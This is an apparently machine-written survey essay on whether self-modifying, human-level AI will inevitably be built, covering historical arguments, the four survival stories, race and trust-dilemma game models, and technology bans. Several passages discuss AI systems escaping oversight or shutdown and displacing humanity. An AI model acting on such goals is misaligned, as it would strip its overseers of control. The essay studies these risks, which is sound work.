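# Whether human-level self-modifying AI would inevitably be built, and what that would mean for human survival

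## The argument and the claims it depends on

One argument about artificial intelligence holds that someone will eventually build an AI that is as capable as a person and can improve itself, whatever others do to prevent it, and that this AI would soon replace humanity. Versions of the argument go back to 1863. Some of the people who made it wanted the machines stopped, some wanted them built quickly, and some thought that nobody had much choice.

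The argument runs together three claims:

1. Someone will build a human-level, self-modifying AI despite attempts at prevention (the building claim).
2. That AI, or a successor it designs, will soon far surpass people (the surpassing claim).
3. It will then displace humanity, quickly and completely (the displacement claim).

Each claim needs its own support, because people could build a self-modifying AI that levels off at roughly human ability, or one that is far more intelligent than they are but leaves them alone.

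Human-level AI here means an AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, about as well as a skilled person. Much of the early literature uses a stricter definition, under which the machine must outperform the cleverest person alive. A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any person in nearly every field. Self-modifying AI means an AI that can change its own program, its training process or its trained weights (the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how it behaves), and keep the changes. A chatbot that picks up a user's preferences in one conversation and forgets them afterwards does not qualify.

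The argument requires an AI to be both human-level and self-modifying because designing AI is intellectual work. A human-level AI can do that work, and if it can also modify itself, it can apply the results to itself. This might lead to recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves itself or its successor and the improved version carries out the next round.

Displacement means that humanity loses control over its future to AI systems. This covers a wide range of outcomes, from comfortable human lives to extinction. The displacement claim is narrower because it requires the loss of control to be fast and complete.

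### From Butler's letter to Good's change of mind

Samuel Butler, later known as a novelist, published the letter *Darwin Among the Machines* in a Christchurch, New Zealand, newspaper in June 1863, signing it "Cellarius". He treated machinery as a new kingdom of life beside plants and animals, and observed that it was developing far faster than either. He argued that usefulness to people shaped machines as natural selection shaped animals. He added that people were giving machines increasing power to regulate themselves, and that this power would one day serve machines as intellect serves humans. Butler concluded that machine supremacy was "simply a question of time", but gave no date beyond "the course of ages".

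In Butler's account, machines displace humans without exterminating them. They keep people as people keep horses and dogs, and treat them kindly, because machines cannot reproduce without human labour. Butler admitted that this dependence might end if machines ever developed reproductive organs of their own. His remedy, offered half in jest, was to destroy every machine at once. If anyone objected that this was impossible, he replied, the objection proved that human servitude had already begun. This is a weak argument for inevitability, because it treats people's unwillingness to give up all machines as proof that they cannot give up any. Butler does not consider a ban on one dangerous kind.

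A century later, the statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism by which machines would surpass humans. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that could far surpass any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The argument starts from a machine that is already superhuman. Good guessed that if someone could build a machine of ordinary human ability, doubling the money would probably be enough to build an ultraintelligent one.

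Good was more modest about whether the machine would be built, calling it "more probable than not" within the twentieth century, which ended without one. He also wanted it built, and opened his paper by claiming that human survival depends on building it early. He called it the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to control it. Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, points out that people who quote Good usually leave out both the opening claim and the proviso.

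Rivalry between nations entered the argument soon afterwards. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a timeline of early writing on the subject, quotes a 1966 passage in which a writer named Cade makes almost the whole modern argument. Cade argued that a nation that built a superhuman machine would want to use it fully, so it would let the machine make the major policy decisions. Restricting the machine's information would make its decisions worse. Nations led by machines would dominate the others, and this alone guaranteed that somebody would make the attempt, "if not in the Western world, then elsewhere". Cade thus uses competition between states to support both the building claim and the displacement claim. The roboticist Hans Moravec, whom lukeprog also quotes, reached a similar conclusion in 1988 for a different reason. He granted that intelligent machines threaten human existence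 and held that people have very little choice but to build them, because a culture that stops growing will eventually meet a virus or an asteroid that it cannot handle.

The best-known statement of inevitability is in *Technological Singularity* (1993), by the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge, who used "the Singularity" for the creation of greater-than-human intelligence and the runaway progress that would follow. Vinge allowed that it might prove impossible, perhaps because the philosophers who denied that machines can think were right, or because single neurons do so much computing that the machines of 1992 fell ten orders of magnitude short of a brain. In that case, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s and nothing would ever "wake up". But he argued that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will". He wrote that progress would continue even if every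 government understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it, because each advance in automation brings such economic and military advantage that "forbidding such things merely assures that someone else will get them first".

Besides AI, Vinge listed computer networks, close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human mind as routes to superhuman intelligence, so a ban on AI alone would leave the others open. He thought physical extinction was possible and perhaps not the worst outcome, and he rejected proposals to confine a superhuman machine. Yet he also wrote that people set off the change and have some freedom to choose how it begins.

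Vinge's reasoning gives good reason to think that a ban by one country alone would fail, since its rivals would carry on. Against a ban that also binds the rivals, his argument depends on a defector, an actor who builds the technology although others abstain or forbid it. It also depends on governments still seeing the technology as a prize when they expect it to destroy them, which seems odd at first. The best reply on Vinge's behalf is that he writes of the advantage of *every* advance in automation. No single step need look fatal, so a government that would refuse the last step may willingly take all the others.

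Good came to the same view. In 1998 the computing branch of the IEEE, an engineers' association, gave him an award and asked for a biography, which he wrote in the third person. After Good died, his longtime assistant gave Barrat a copy. In it Good quotes the opening of the 1965 paper and says he now suspects that "survival" should read "extinction". He writes that competition between nations leaves people unable to stop a machine takeover, and he calls them lemmings. He says almost nothing else about it, so the passage is evidence of what he came to believe but adds little argument. It does separate two claims that people tend to blur. Good expected the machine to outrun people because of the intelligence explosion, but he thought nobody could prevent the takeover because of rivalry between nations.

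The philosopher John Gray (2023) makes a more recent version of the argument, based on the absence of anyone in charge rather than on rivalry. In *The human era is ending*, he argues that humanity cannot stop or steer AI because humanity does not exist as a collective agent. There are only multitudes of people with conflicting purposes. This is true, but it doesn't show that AI can't be stopped or steered, since governments agreed to ban chemical weapons without any such agent. Gray accepts only part of the older argument. He doesn't expect a single global machine mind, thinks that rival AI systems may destroy one another, and allows that some societies might opt out of the technology.

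### Eventually, or within so many years

Butler gave no date for the event, while Good gave one that has already passed. Vinge said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030, which is now four years away. Whether the argument sounds obvious or reckless depends a good deal on whether a reader takes it to mean that the event will happen eventually or by a particular date.

Eventual inevitability is the claim that someone will build the AI eventually, with no date given. Dated inevitability is the claim that someone will build it within a stated number of years, whatever anyone does to stop it. Fernando Borretti (2026), in *On Inevitability*, calls the dated kind "n-inevitable", where n is the number of years, and complains that using "inevitable" without a date lets people slide from one claim to the other. Over the whole future almost anything will happen, and even human extinction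 is eventually inevitable, if only because of thermodynamics.

The eventual claim does not imply the dated one. An event with a 1% chance each year is almost certain to happen eventually but unlikely to happen in the next decade. Unlike the eventual claim, the dated claim also implies that no treaty, law or refusal would delay superintelligence past the limit. Someone can believe that superintelligence is bound to arrive within the next ten thousand years and that a ban signed now would prevent it for a century.

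Eventual inevitability also gives no reason to build the machine now. Borretti compares the inference to reasoning that because you will die someday, you may as well die today. Delay is valuable in itself to the people who live through it, and they may use the time to learn how to build the machine more safely. Concluding that we should build it requires a further premise. One possible premise is that building it early would avert some other disaster, as Good thought in 1965 and Moravec in 1988. Another is that somebody worse will build it soon if we don't, and that our building it first would improve the result. This second premise depends on the dated claim. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses the eventual claim more carefully. It starts from the premise that superintelligence is just a matter of time and argues that this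 is a reason to worry about AI safety.

Borretti argues against the dated claim by pointing to how few people can do the work. By his count, two companies in one city are advancing the frontier of AI, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars, and they hire from the same small pool of researchers. Only the United States and China are in the race. Nuclear proliferation once looked far harder to stop, when Indonesia, Sweden and Switzerland all wanted the bomb. This is a strong point about the present, but it doesn't tell us how long the work will stay so expensive. Having few builders also makes a ban easier to enforce, but it doesn't make anyone want to enact one.

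Borretti rejects three common arguments that someone will always want to defect and build superintelligence. The first is that it is worth too much money to leave alone. He replies that people would not be the ones to receive the money, and that rich societies have already given up valuable technologies out of caution, including nuclear power. The second is that China will build it if America does not. He replies that the Chinese government can understand the danger as well as anyone and has no interest in destroying itself. The third appeals to historical destiny, which he considers plain superstition because the same trend lines would support several mutually exclusive futures.

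The replies about money and about China both assume that the decision-makers accept the displacement claim. A government that thinks the danger is exaggerated sees a very large prize and a rival pursuing it. A more convincing case that the machine would displace everyone therefore weakens the case that somebody will build it regardless. Borretti observes that belief in the building claim also speeds development, because an executive who is sure that the machine is coming soon concludes that the company must build it first.

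### Four ways the argument can fail

Someone who rejects the conclusion must think that some step in the argument will fail. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) considers two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that extremely powerful AI systems will destroy humanity. It describes four main "survival stories" in which one of the premises turns out false.

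In the "technical plateau" story, the science is too hard. Perhaps intelligence is not a single quantity that can keep rising, or perhaps larger language models never learn to plan. Cappelen and colleagues reply that obstacles to today's methods matter for the next few decades, while their question covers a few thousand years. They add that the danger may not require superintelligence. Millions of human-level AIs that controlled much of the economy and many weapons could come into conflict with people and win because there were so many of them. If that is right, the building claim could support the displacement claim without the surpassing claim, and people would not be safe just because AI never exceeded human level.

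Cultural plateau is a ban on research into more capable AI. It faces the obstacles that Cade and Vinge described, because many decision-makers do not believe in the danger, the rewards are large, and each party bears only part of the risk it creates. Cappelen and colleagues, in a reply to their critics, add that a ban in Europe alone would probably do nothing to slow the United States or China. They also grant that when risk builds up gradually, no single year of development may cause alarm. They think the most likely trigger for a ban is an accident that frightens people, is clearly the fault of an AI system, and is hard to blame on a fixable defect. To count as a success, the ban has to hold for thousands of years. A ban that collapsed after a century would therefore be a failure, even though it would refute the claim that the AI must arrive within fifty years.

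In the alignment story, powerful AI systems do not destroy humanity because doing so would not serve their goals. They could simply be indifferent to people, for instance if they cared only about obscure mathematics or left for space. But even indifferent systems could come into conflict with people, because most goals use up resources people also want and because people will try to control the systems. Indifferent AI also makes a poor product, so companies would build another kind.

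In the remaining story, oversight, people reliably detect dangerous systems and switch them off. The authors worry that this may not last, because every safeguard depends on something fallible, such as a human supervisor or a shutdown switch, and small risks add up over millennia. Success also adds to the danger, because researchers go on to build stronger systems as long as the current ones are safe.

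These stories can work against one another. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a safety device that stops an AI before it can destroy a small city. Because the city survives, nobody bans anything, and some years later a stronger system gets past the same device and destroys humanity. They think safety researchers should prepare to turn an accident, or a near miss, into a ban, though they do not conclude that anyone should let accidents happen.

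To put a number on all this, they treat the stories as four layers of protection and ask how likely each is to fail *given that the earlier ones have failed*. Suppose that each has a 90% chance of failing on those terms. Then the chance that all four fail is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.9⁴ = 0.6561,

or about 66%. Because each figure is conditional on the failures before it, the multiplication does not assume that the layers are independent. It does depend heavily on the figures put in. With a 50% chance of failure at each layer the answer is about 6%, and with 10% it is one in ten thousand. A ninefold disagreement about each layer becomes a disagreement of more than six thousand times about the whole. Nobody has measured any of these inputs, so the 66% illustrates a method and should not pass for a finding. The method is still useful for showing what optimism costs. A person who thinks it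 an even bet that science or a ban will hold AI back, and who wants the total risk below 5%, has to be 90% sure that alignment or oversight will work if AI does become powerful.

Critics have argued for both lower and higher estimates. Dung (2025), in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, objects that the list leaves out some survival stories, especially ones with many superhuman AI systems, so the method gives an upper bound. In their reply, Cappelen and colleagues accept this in principle and add a fifth story, in which AI systems with acceptable goals restrain the rest, but they doubt that the list misses much else. At the same 90% chance of failure, a fifth layer would lower the 66% to 59%. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, argues that for someone with no grounds to favour any outcome, the dependence between layers makes the probability of destruction higher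 than it first seems. Grossi also distinguishes risk, where roughly speaking the odds can be estimated, from uncertainty, where they cannot, and the inputs here look much more like uncertainty.

The figure also measures something narrower than displacement. Cappelen and colleagues count extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. They do not count a world in which AI systems govern but leave people largely free in their private lives. That world is also displacement as defined here, because humanity would have lost control of its future. The same inputs therefore put the chance of displacement at 66% at least, and probably higher.

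Evidence on the building claim comes from formal models, the history of restrained technologies, measurements of cost, and the design and politics of treaties. Evidence on the surpassing claim comes from experiments with AI systems that modify themselves and observations of how fast AI research is moving inside the laboratories. The displacement claim has the least direct evidence, since nobody has yet observed a superintelligence. It rests mainly on reasoning about goals and control, with some support from the behaviour of existing systems. Surveys record what experts believe about all three claims.

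## Formal models of whether every actor can be kept from building it

The broadest argument that human-level AI will be built applies to technology in general. In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a "technological completion conjecture", which holds that if scientific and technological development efforts "do not effectively cease", people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. Even if nobody wants a capability very much and funders neglect the research, general progress in instruments and understanding keeps making that research easier, until a tiny effort is enough to finish it. On this view, a ban on human-level AI gets harder to keep with every decade, because chips and algorithms developed for other purposes make it easier to build.

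Bostrom describes two ways in which the conjecture could be false. A capability might be physically possible but too difficult to achieve with any amount of work. Or people might continue research in general but never develop one particular technology, as would happen under a lasting ban on superintelligence. Using the conjecture to prove that such a ban must fail would therefore be circular, because the conjecture already assumes that it would.

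The conjecture is also too weak to support the claim that the AI would be built, because it concerns capabilities, and a capability can have more than one source. If biologically enhanced people supplied the superhuman intelligence, as Vinge thought they might, the conjecture would hold even if nobody had built the AI. Bostrom also points out that obtaining a capability does not mean anyone will use it.

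### Small chances over many years

The conjecture carries no date, and some simple arithmetic shows how much depends on that. Let p be the chance that someone builds the AI in a given year if nobody has built it before. If p never changes, the chance that someone has built it after t years is

1 − (1 − p)^t.

With p at 1%, this is about 10% after ten years, 63% after a hundred and practically 100% after a thousand.

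The long-run certainty disappears if p falls fast enough. Suppose p is 1% a year for the first decade and halves every decade after that, perhaps because inspectors improve or because abstaining becomes a habit. The yearly chances then add up to 10% + 5% + 2.5% and so on, which never exceeds 20%, and the probability that anyone ever builds the AI never passes about 18%. In general, somebody is certain to build it eventually only if the sum of the yearly chances grows without limit.

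The sum of the yearly chances can grow very slowly, even if it grows without limit. If the chance is 1% in the first year, half of 1% in the second, a third of 1% in the third and so on, the AI is eventually inevitable. Yet after a thousand years the chance that anyone has built it is only 7%.

Bostrom's mechanism has the opposite effect, raising p if the technology keeps getting easier while prevention stays the same. If p starts at 1% a year and doubles every decade, the total chance that the AI is built is 26% after twenty years, 51% after thirty and 96% after fifty. All these yearly figures are invented, but they show where the disagreement lies. Someone who calls the AI inevitable within fifty years must assume that p is high or rising. That assumption is about costs and enforcement, and a conjecture about the very long run can't settle it.

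### When the most optimistic actor decides

The yearly chance depends partly on how many actors could build the AI, which is an empirical question. The number matters partly because people make honest mistakes. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group in which any member can carry out a project alone. Every member wants the common good, but the project is in fact harmful. Each member estimates its value with some random error and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. The project is therefore carried out if even one member overestimates its value by enough, so the outcome depends on the most optimistic member's estimate.

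Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse, after the winner's curse in auctions, where the bidder who most overestimates an item's value wins it and overpays. If each of N actors has a chance p of wrongly going ahead, and they err independently, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With p at 5%, that is 23% for five actors and 99% for a hundred. Bostrom and colleagues also work through a case in which the harm is as large as the typical error (one standard deviation). Each actor then has a 16% chance of wrongly going ahead, and with four actors the chance that at least one does is about 50%.

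The result depends heavily on the assumption that actors err independently. Actors who read the same papers and watch the same accidents will tend to be right or wrong together. Suppose that the evidence is misleading in one case out of ten, and each actor then has an even chance of going ahead, while in the other nine cases nobody does. Each actor's overall chance of error is still 5%. But the chance that somebody goes ahead is just under 10% with five actors and still only 10% with a hundred, because nobody goes ahead unless the evidence is misleading. If judgements matched perfectly, the figure would be 5% for any number of actors.

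Policing also lowers the risk. If the others catch and stop nine out of ten would-be builders, each actor's chance of success falls from 5% to 0.5%. This nearly solves the problem when there are five actors, because the chance that at least one succeeds is then only 2.5%. With a hundred actors, that chance is 39%, which is still quite dangerous.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest ways for well-meaning actors to correct their bias towards action. They can pool their information, though this may not produce agreement. They can also discount their own enthusiasm by asking what it would mean to be the only one in favour. In one version of the model, a lone actor should act on any positive estimate, but two actors should each wait for an estimate of 0.54 standard deviations above zero, and four should wait for a full standard deviation. Or they can leave the decision to a majority vote, the law,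 or an arbitrarily chosen member, such as the tallest. This last method removes the bias because the tallest member is wrong no more often than anyone else. National law is less effective because the most optimistic country will permit what the others forbid.

The same arithmetic makes treaties harder to reach. If an agreement needs every signature, any one party can block it. If each of five parties has a 5% chance of wrongly refusing, they will fail to agree 23% of the time.

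Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the mathematics but doubts that the curse often operates unchecked. Many cities could probably afford to cool the planet by spraying sulphates into the upper atmosphere, but it is hard to imagine one doing so over everyone else's objections. Long negotiations make parties share their estimates, and powerful countries overrule the few who still disagree. Armstrong expects the curse to matter most for rare catastrophes, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and he says future AI fits all three descriptions, so his argument is much less reassuring about superintelligence than about geoengineering.

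The forum post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* objects that people who acted alone have often benefited the world. That bears on whether to discourage them, not on how often they act. The post's list of forces that already hold such people back is more useful here. It includes conformity, loyalty, punishment and the withholding of money and promotion. All of these lower the chance that a would-be builder makes progress, and the basic formula includes none of them.

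### Racing to be first

Cade and Vinge expected rivalry, not honest error, to defeat a ban. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of rivals who know that haste is dangerous. Each of n teams has an ability c, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The AI works with probability equal to the winner's s. If it works, the winner gets a payoff of 1 and every other team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. Otherwise there is a disaster and everyone gets 0. At e = 0 a team doesn't care which team succeeds, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

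Suppose first that no team knows anyone's ability, including its own. If all choose the same safety level, each wins with probability 1/n. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth se to it. It also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the races it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, so that se/μ = 1/n, or

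s = μ/(en),

with s capped at 1. At that point nobody gains by changing course alone, which is what game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. More teams and more enmity both lower safety. A larger μ raises it, because ability then decides the race and cutting corners gains little.

The table gives the results of Armstrong and colleagues' formulas for μ = 2, where the gap between the best and worst possible teams is twice what a team could gain by dropping all precautions.

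| Teams | Enmity | Risk of disaster if nobody knows any team's ability | If each team knows only its own | If every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Surprisingly, the race is more dangerous when teams know one another's ability. The leader then takes only as much care as its lead allows, which is very little in a close race. Teams that know nothing about ability can't tell when the race is close, so they don't take less care in response. This complicates arms control, which usually depends on each side knowing what the other is doing.

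These patterns have exceptions. If teams know only their own ability and ability matters a lot, having more teams can be safer, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team seldom beats many others. With μ = 5 and enmity e = 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to 1.3%. When ability matters little and enmity is low, it can be safer for teams to know each other's abilities as well as their own. With two teams and μ = e = 0.5, this knowledge lowers the risk from 78% to 67%.

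The model assumes that somebody will build the AI, though, so it is not evidence that building it is inevitable. Teams can choose how careful to be but cannot choose to stop. They would have little reason to stop anyway, since the worst disaster is no worse for them than losing to a hated rival. The model does show how competition makes the AI more dangerous.

### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

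People who think rivals cannot agree to stop usually have a prisoner's dilemma in mind. In that game, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint to mutual defection. Each will therefore break any unenforced agreement. In a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, each side prefers restraint if the other also restrains itself, and races only if it expects the other to race. A trust dilemma can still end in a race, but each side will keep an unenforced agreement if it is confident enough that the other is keeping it too.

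Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the United States and China face a trust dilemma. They start from an assumption made by those who want America to race, that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. If so, they argue, rivals have a strong reason to steal the project's results or attack it before it is finished. Losing control of a machine that can defeat any army would be fatal, and such a sudden advantage implies that AI would be improving too fast for anyone to learn how to control it. Even if the machine obeyed, the few people in charge of it could overthrow their own government. A state that cares above all about its survival should therefore prefer that nobody races.

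Katzke and Futerman illustrate this with payoffs of 10 to each side if both hold back and 1 to each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If q is the chance that the rival holds back, holding back has an expected payoff of 10q and racing has one of 2q + (1 − q), so restraint is the better choice once q exceeds 1/9, or about 11%. If the payoff for mutual restraint were 3 instead of 10, q would have to exceed 50%. This is why they think verification, or checking that the other parties are keeping an agreement, could be far from perfect and still be good enough.

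This reassuring result depends on the assumed payoff of 10. Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which a government does build superintelligence. The government believes that it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds, that China has a 20% chance of building superintelligence if it does not, and that Chinese victory and human extinction are equally bad. Its decision still depends on what it expects of its rival, because it would not build if an agreement brought the 20% below 10%.

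Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, derive both games from a single model. Writing for the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advises governments, they let two countries develop AI either at a baseline pace or at an accelerated and riskier one. The first to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly human-level AI) gets A and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c. When both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of coming first, and a country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a smaller chance, x. Accelerating alone therefore adds 0.5 − x to a country's chance of coming first, and the countries face a prisoner's dilemma if

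(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

Mutual restraint is stable if the shared cost c is larger than the gain from defecting. Suppose the winner gets 10, the loser gets 4, and a cautious country has a 30% chance of winning against a hasty one. Defecting then raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to 70%, which is worth 0.2 × 6 = 1.2, so any shared cost above 1.2 makes restraint stable. Whether the two governments hold back depends on what they believe these numbers to be.

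Abraham and colleagues then let the countries choose again in each round until one reaches AGI. While AGI is remote, ordinary returns from AI matter most, and countries can sustain restraint if it yields more in the meantime than mutual acceleration and if each threatens to accelerate permanently after a violation. As AGI gets closer, the final prize and danger matter more, so restraint becomes harder to sustain if the prize outweighs the danger and easier if the reverse is true. In another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) starts from a game in which the two powers end up sabotaging each other, and finds that repeated play, breakthrough weapons and the option of a preemptive strike each make matters worse. Conditions for cooperation might appear only when Root adds existential risk that builds up over time.

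Whether a race is a prisoner's dilemma depends on how the danger compares with the prize. The forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* expresses this as a threshold. Each side gets 0 if nobody builds superintelligence. Winning with a controlled AI is worth W, and losing control is worth −D. Racing against a rival who has stopped is a bad bet if the probability of losing control is greater than W/(W + D). For someone who thinks losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, that threshold is 10%.

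This threshold does not depend on how bad it would be to lose the race, but the amount of trust that restraint requires does. The post quotes a critic, Hunter Ash, who argues that nuclear deterrence cannot be copied here because a country can build nuclear weapons and hold them in reserve, whereas a country that has given up superintelligence cannot respond when a rival switches one on. That fear is reasonable. Suppose W is 1, D is 9 and the chance of losing control is 20%. If the harm from losing the race is 1, a side should hold back when it is at least 44% confident that its rival will too. If the harm is 5, it needs to be 71% confident. Fear of defeat can therefore break an agreement even where both sides would honour it if they were sure of each other.

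### How bad a catastrophe would have to be

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use a fuller model to ask when a moratorium serves each state's own interest. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. Their two states choose either to race or to pause, and four quantities determine what each should do:

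- the capability gap Δ, the lead that the stronger state has in computing power, research and wealth
- the winner's advantage W, from 0 if it hardly matters who wins to 1 if the winner takes everything
- the cost C of an uncontrolled superintelligence, measured against a safe win, which is worth 1
- the uncertainty σ, which determines how much luck can outweigh capability.

A safe loss is worth 1 − W. Pausing means choosing maximum safety, and racing means going faster with a 15% chance of catastrophe if the racing state wins. Roussel and colleagues chose the 15% figure based on expert surveys, none of which yielded it directly. A catastrophe strikes both states, and its harm, C, can be larger than 1 because extinction may be much worse than victory is good.

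A stripped-down example shows how the reasoning goes. It is an illustration and not the model in the paper. Two equal states compete for a prize worth 1, the winner takes all, and there is a 15% chance of catastrophe if anyone races. If both pause, each has an even chance of a safe win later, which is worth 0.5. A state that races alone is sure to finish first, so it gets the prize with probability 0.85 and the catastrophe with probability 0.15, which is worth 0.85 − 0.15C. Pausing together is stable if

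0.5 > 0.85 − 0.15C, that is, if C > 0.35/0.15 ≈ 2.33.

Each state therefore keeps the agreement only if it considers catastrophe more than about 2.3 times as bad as winning is good. Anyone who takes extinction seriously would easily meet that condition.

However, the threshold depends heavily on the risk. The catastrophe must be 9 times as bad as winning is good if the risk is 5%, 49 times as bad if it is 1%, and only 0.67 times as bad if it is 30%. Two governments with the same values could easily fall on opposite sides of the threshold because only one of them believes its own safety engineers.

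A state can still be tempted to race when C passes the bar. In this example, if its rival races, pausing gives up an even chance of the prize without reducing the 15% risk, so the state should race however large C is. When C is 3, pausing is the better choice only if the state is at least 81% confident that its rival will pause too, and when C is 10 the threshold falls to 27%.

A moratorium is worth 0.5 here only because somebody eventually wins. Roussel and colleagues make the same assumption, modelling a pause as a temporary halt followed by a safe superintelligence. But the claim that human-level self-modifying AI will inevitably be built depends on whether people can keep everyone from ever building it. If mutual restraint means that nobody ever gets the prize, it is worth 0, and the condition becomes 0 > 0.85 − 0.15C, or C > 5.67, which is the forum post's threshold with the risk set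 at 15%. A permanent ban requires more of each state than a pause does, so results that favour a moratorium are weaker evidence against the claim that such AI will inevitably be built someday than against the claim that it will inevitably be built by a given date.

In the full model, luck and differences in strength blur these lines, and Roussel and colleagues find four "strategic worlds":

- Preemption, where both states race because each fears the other's victory more than catastrophe
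- Trust, where both prefer to pause together, but each will race if it expects the other to
- Safe Harmony, where C is so high that mutual pausing is the only stable outcome
- Subversion, where the stronger state pauses because it is likely to win anyway, and the weaker one races to exploit its caution.

For equal states with W at 1 and σ at 0.1, the formulas give Preemption when C is below about 1.6, Trust when C is between about 1.6 and 8.9, and Safe Harmony when C is higher. Doubling σ lowers the two boundaries to about 0.8 and 2.2. With σ still at 0.1, lowering W to 0.7 moves them to about 0.8 and 5.9. Sharing the benefits of AI with the loser would therefore help a moratorium even if nobody changed their mind about the danger.

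Subversion requires one state to be ahead of the other. If the leader would win 88% of the time when both follow the same policy (again with W at 1 and σ at 0.1), Subversion occurs when C lies between about 1.4 and 3.6. By racing while the leader does not, the weaker state raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. Vinge's worry that a ban hands the technology to someone else is correct under these conditions, because the weaker state would race anyway.

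Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, and conclude that such uncertainty favours a pause. But in their equations the two states' chances of winning always add up to 1, so one of them always succeeds. σ actually measures how unpredictable the winner is. When luck matters more, a burst of speed improves a state's chances less, so larger values of σ favour restraint. To represent doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, the model would need a third outcome in which nobody builds it.

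### More than two players

All these results show that a certain policy is stable if states value the outcomes in a certain way, but the authors assumed those payoffs and did not measure them. By contrast, *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) reaches a bleak conclusion by equally careful reasoning. Dasdan calls a situation a structural tragedy when, among other conditions, each actor does better by defecting whatever the others do, although all would gain from universal restraint. Dasdan gives computer-checked proofs that these two payoff conditions alone make universal defection the only equilibrium in a single round. Dasdan argues that AI development fits the pattern when its payoffs meet the conditions. Katzke and Futerman deny that the payoffs do, and no theorem can settle whether they are right.

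Dasdan also draws on older work about large groups. If defecting brings a fixed private gain and does a fixed amount of total harm that N actors share equally, each actor bears only 1/N of the harm, so the temptation to defect grows with the number of actors. This model describes pollution well but extinction poorly, because an actor who dies in a catastrophe loses everything no matter how many others die.

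Having more rivals also makes restraint harder to sustain, because in a trust dilemma, holding back makes sense for a state only if all the others do too. If each of ten rivals has a 95% chance of keeping an agreement, independently of the rest, the chance that all ten keep it is 60%. With a hundred rivals, it is 0.6%. Roussel and colleagues expect that adding players would shrink the range of conditions in which a moratorium is rational. They justify modeling only two on the grounds that few countries have the chips and the talent.

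Repeated play can solve many such problems because actors can punish whoever defects. Dasdan gives an exact condition under which this works. But punishment requires a later round, and others may be unable to punish a defector who controls a superintelligence.

The states in these models are simpler than real ones. Roussel and colleagues note that a country's policy results from contests among people inside it, and that a government facing an election may prefer a quick gain that is bad for the country. A company may prefer it too, because a firm that would collect the profits while the whole world shared the risk has a much lower C, relative to its prize, than the state that regulates it.

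The models mostly leave out small groups that get hold of enough computing power, leaders who think the danger is a hoax, and people who would welcome the end of humanity. An agreement between the United States and China could be stable without changing what these actors want. A ban would stop them only if someone could find their project and shut it down in time.

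## The historical record of technologies restrained and bans broken

The models in the last section rest on assumptions about what each actor stands to gain. Historical cases show what people did when the gains and dangers were real, how long those who broke bans stayed hidden, and what happened after they were found. No earlier technology could redesign itself, so these cases apply to AI only with some adjustment.

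### Collections of technologies that people gave up

*Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay by the AI law and governance researcher Matthijs Maas on the legal forum Verfassungsblog, argues that there are surprisingly many valuable technologies that everybody left alone, including some that people at the time thought inevitable. There should be few if Vinge was right that forbidding an advantage only hands it to somebody else. Maas counted about 160 candidate cases, covering delays, decisions never to build something, and decisions to abandon it afterwards, but added that many of them need much more investigation.

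Some of the candidates are clearer cases of restraint than others. The physicist Edward Teller planned a 10-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, and nobody built it. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up radiological "death dust" weapons, even though an attempt to ban them by treaty had failed. These look like real restraint over something a military might have wanted. But the list also includes mechanised sawmills, which English investors avoided for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them, and the electric car, which Maas says lost out in the early 1900s because buyers thought petrol engines more masculine. Poor batteries seem a likelier explanation. Maas grants that fear of a technology is often hard to separate from doubts about whether it would work.

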